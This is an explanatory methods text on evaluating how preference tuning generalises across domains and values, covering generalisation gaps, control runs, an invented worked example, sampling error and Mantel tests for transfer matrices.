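Researchers often measure overfitting by subtracting a model's score on unfamiliar data from its score on familiar data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) uses this "generalisation gap" and treats a smaller gap as a sign of robustness. But a model that has learned nothing can also have a small gap, and a large gap may only mean that the unfamiliar test is harder.

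*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, January 2026) illustrates both problems. It trained models on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. In one experiment, the models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. A GPT-5-nano judge compared each summary with a human-written one. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that Llama-3.1-8B's summaries won.

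| Training on Reddit data | Reddit | News | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favor those that a reward model scores above the group's average. In a study by Karouzos and colleagues, the models trained with GRPO and DPO did about equally well on news. The GRPO model has a small gap between Reddit and news because it gained only 3 points on Reddit after SFT, while the DPO model gained 30. These results cast doubt on the study's conclusion that DPO over-specialises to the training domain and that GRPO prevents this.

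The comparison with the untrained model matters even more, because Llama already had a 29-point gap before any training. Over all of its training, the DPO model gained 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so nearly all of its improvement carried over.

OLMo-3-7B provides better evidence of over-specialisation. It began with almost no gap between the domains, scoring 41.8% on Reddit and 39.1% on news. After SFT on news summaries and DPO on Reddit preferences, it scored 91.0% on Reddit and 60.4% on news. It gained 49 points on Reddit but only 21 on news, even though its SFT data came from the news domain.

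In a safety experiment, the training data covered cybercrime and the test covered violence. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime raised Llama's share of safe answers from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from similarly small gains after SFT that refusing cybercrime requests doesn't transfer to violence. But a test of transfer needs a clear effect on the training topic first, and the model had barely learned to refuse cybercrime requests, so there was little to transfer.

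In the same study, a larger "teacher" model wrote the preferred summaries for news articles, and DPO on this data raised Llama's news score from 58.1% to 78.5%. The gain could have come from practice with news or from the teacher's better writing. As a control, the researchers had the teacher write summaries of Reddit posts, and training on those raised the news score only to 62.9%. So about 4.8 of the 20.4 points came from the teacher's better writing, and the other 15.6 from training on news.

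The model also learned a template from the teacher's summaries. About 10% of its news summaries followed a fixed pattern that began with "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human-written ones. The judge didn't penalise this because each summary was fluent on its own. On cooking questions, models trained only on engineering answers lost 3 to 4 points when a second judge checked for answers in the wrong style. A judge's overall rating can therefore hide overfitting to a style.

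Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained a reward model based on LLaMA-30B to judge answers about Python programming. It picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, partly because reward models tended to prefer text that is predictable to a language model, and the more predictable answer was often the better one. Their benchmark therefore subtracts a baseline, which is the score of a simple rule that always picks the more predictable answer.

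### A protocol for testing transfer

The following steps assume that a researcher wants to know whether training on caution changes how a model handles other trade-offs.

1. Split the data by trade-off before splitting it by scenario. Reserve one trade-off for decisions such as when to stop training, and keep at least one other unseen until the end. Set aside new scenarios of the trained trade-off to measure the on-target effect.
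2. Run every test on the untrained model. Without these scores, a hard test looks like failed transfer and an easy one looks like success.
3. Train a value-neutral control on the same number of examples in the same format. Its choices should depend on something irrelevant, such as which option mentions a train.
4. Train a shuffled-label control on the original scenarios, choosing the preferred answer at random. This keeps the subject matter and wording but removes the lesson about caution.
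5. Train another copy on the opposite side. If caution itself causes a change, training on risk-taking should push the same score the other way.
6. Repeat the tests with the options in reverse order, with new wording, and with free-form answers.
7. Save the model at several points during training and follow its on-target and held-out scores.
8. Repeat the runs with new random seeds and new samples of training data.

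If the prompt names a side, the value-neutral control can teach the model to match an option to a description, so subtracting its score removes that general skill from the result. Shuffled labels instead teach the model to ignore the description. A model trained on them could score below the untrained model, and subtracting that score would exaggerate transfer. Shuffled labels are safer when the prompts name no side.

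The value-neutral SFT that Liu and colleagues ran before DPO partly separates transfer from overfitting. A further DPO run on 4,000 response pairs with randomly assigned preferences would show how much of the remaining change comes from DPO itself.

Reversing the option order is especially important for small models like Agarwal and Choudhury's, which began by mostly picking the first option. If the cautious option came first in 70% of the test questions, a model that did this would look cautious regardless of the options' content.

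### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains one copy of a small model on cautious answers and another on bold ones, using only the risk trade-off. She also trains the two controls. Each test has 400 two-option questions, and the prompts don't name a side. The table shows the percentage of answers that favor the side in brackets. Unreadable answers count against the model.

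| Test trade-off | Untrained | Neutral control | Shuffled control | Trained on caution | Trained on risk-taking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk (caution) | 42 | 50 | 50 | 84 | 17 |
| Gratification (delayed) | 44 | 53 | 52 | 66 | 41 |
| Competition (collaboration) | 45 | 56 | 55 | 56 | 55 |
| Decision style (analytical) | 47 | 57 | 58 | 63 | 62 |

The cautious model scored 22, 11 and 16 points higher than the untrained model on the three held-out trade-offs. These gains do not necessarily mean that caution makes a model more patient, more collaborative and more analytical.

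Training on caution raised the collaboration score by 11 points to 56%, but the neutral control also scored 56%, so the caution examples themselves added nothing. Both scores rose because the untrained model often gave answers that the scorer couldn't read, and any training in the right format fixed that.

The gain on delayed gratification falls from 22 points to 13 after the same subtraction. Training on risk-taking moves this score 12 points below the control, so reversing the trained side reverses the effect. Transfer between values should produce this pattern.

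The analytical score stays 6 points above the control after training on caution and 5 points above it after training on risk-taking, so caution can't be the reason for the higher score. Perhaps practice with any dilemma about risk makes the model compare options more carefully. Terry's sports-preference models showed the same pattern.

If $s_c$, $s_b$ and $s_n$ are the scores after cautious, bold and neutral training, the researcher can separate the part that depends on the side from the part that both runs share:

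$$\text{side effect} = \frac{s_c - s_b}{2}, \qquad \text{common effect} = \frac{s_c + s_b}{2} - s_n$$

The side effect is 12.5 points for delayed gratification and 0.5 for each of the other two held-out trade-offs. The common effect is 5.5 points for analytical decision-making and close to zero elsewhere. The first formula doesn't use the neutral score, so a researcher limited to two runs can learn more by training both sides than by training one side and a control.

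The result also depends on when she stops training. Here are the cautious model's scores at three points:

| Examples seen | Caution, new risk scenarios | Delayed gratification | Held-out gain as a share of on-target gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 68 | 63 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 84 | 66 | 38% |
| 3,000 | 88 | 58 | 13% |

The last column uses gains over the neutral control, which scored 50 and 53. After 3,000 examples, the model is still becoming more cautious about risk, but most of the transfer has disappeared. This suggests it is now learning details specific to the risk scenarios. A researcher who saw only the final scores would conclude that caution hardly transfers.

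The 1,000-example version has the highest score on delayed gratification, but she shouldn't pick it for that reason, since that would fit the choice of model to the final test. She reserved a trade-off in step 1 for this decision. A complete study would train models on each side of all four trade-offs with three random seeds, which takes 24 runs before any controls.

### How many test questions are enough?

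A score is only an estimate of how the model would do on all similar questions. If it gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 60% accuracy on 150 questions, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/150} \approx 0.078$, or about 8 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 52% to 68%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 questions.

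Transfer is measured as the difference between two scores, each of which has some error. If two models each answer a separate set of 150 questions, the margin of error for the difference is about 11 points, which the 13-point gain on delayed gratification would barely exceed. With the 400 questions in the example, the margin is about 7 points, so the 6-point gain on the analytical score could be due to chance.

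Giving both models the same questions usually helps, because some questions are hard for any model. Suppose the training changes 40 of 150 answers, with 30 moving towards delayed gratification and 10 moving away. The net gain is 20 answers, or 13 points, and the margin is

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{40 - 20^2/150}}{150} \approx 0.08$$

The margin is 8 points instead of 11, with no extra questions.

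These margins cover only the choice of test questions. Training the same model again with a different random seed can also change the result, and adding test questions wouldn't remove that variation. If three runs gave gains of 13, 4 and 19 points, the average would be 12, but the 95% interval would be about −7 to 31.

### Does the pattern repeat?

Liu's earlier study, the *may research note*, measured how consistent a transfer matrix is when researchers repeat the training. Liu took nine prohibitions from the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three concerned harm to the user, such as affirming delusions, and the others concerned misinformation and discrimination. Liu trained Olmo-2-7B on one prohibition at a time with DPO and tested each resulting model on all nine, which gave 72 off-target cells in the matrix.

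| Compared with the original matrix | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Same model, new splits into training and test data | About 0.8 |
| A different model, Tulu-3.1-8B | About 0.63 |
| Persona vectors, with no training on the prohibitions | 0.32 |

If each split gives an equally noisy matrix, a correlation of 0.8 between them means about a fifth of the variation in each is noise. This noise also lowers the correlation between models. If both models' matrices are this noisy, removing the noise would raise their correlation from 0.63 to about $0.63/0.8 = 0.79$, so the models would still differ somewhat.

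The new splits test for overfitting to items but not to a template, because they all draw on the same pool of scenarios. A quirk in how the scenarios were written would appear in every matrix. A similar problem affects the predictions. Persona vectors worked better when extracted with prompts from ConflictScope, but the researchers caution that the test prompts also came from ConflictScope.

The training examples also all teach the model to put a prohibition above some other value, such as the user's autonomy. All nine prohibitions could therefore rise in priority together without any special link between, say, white lies and stereotypes. As with the larger matrices from Liu and colleagues, subtracting each tested value's average would remove most of this shared change.

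Treating the 72 cells as separate experiments makes the results look more certain than they are. All the cells in a row come from one trained model, so an unusually strong run raises the whole row. All the cells in a column use the same test questions and starting score, so an error in either affects the whole column.

The persona-vector correlation of 0.32 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.51 if the 72 cells were independent. But vector similarity is symmetric, so the cells have only 36 different predictions. With 36 independent points, the interval would run from about zero to 0.59. The researchers describe 72 cells as a limited sample. Liu and colleagues' later matrices each have 3,185 off-target cells for the 49 values they trained with both methods, but those cells come from only 49 training runs.

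A Mantel test, which permutes rows and columns together, accounts for this dependence. To check whether persona vectors predict transfer, a researcher keeps the matrix of measured effects fixed and shuffles the value names in the table of similarities. If "no white lies" takes the place of "no stereotypes", its whole row and column of similarities move with it. The researcher shuffles the names many times and recalculates the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, that give a correlation at least as high as the original one.

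Shuffling whole values, so that each value's row and column move together, breaks the match between the two tables but keeps each table's internal pattern intact. Shuffling individual cells would break up the rows and columns and make chance agreement look rarer than it is. Liu and colleagues used the Mantel correlation to compare how two models represent 266 values, which form 35,245 pairs.

The test can't produce a low p-value when there are too few values to rearrange. Nine values have 362,880 possible arrangements. With four trade-offs there are only 24, so even if the real arrangement gave the highest correlation, the p-value would be $1/24$, or about 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With three, the lowest possible p-value is $1/6$, so no result could be significant.
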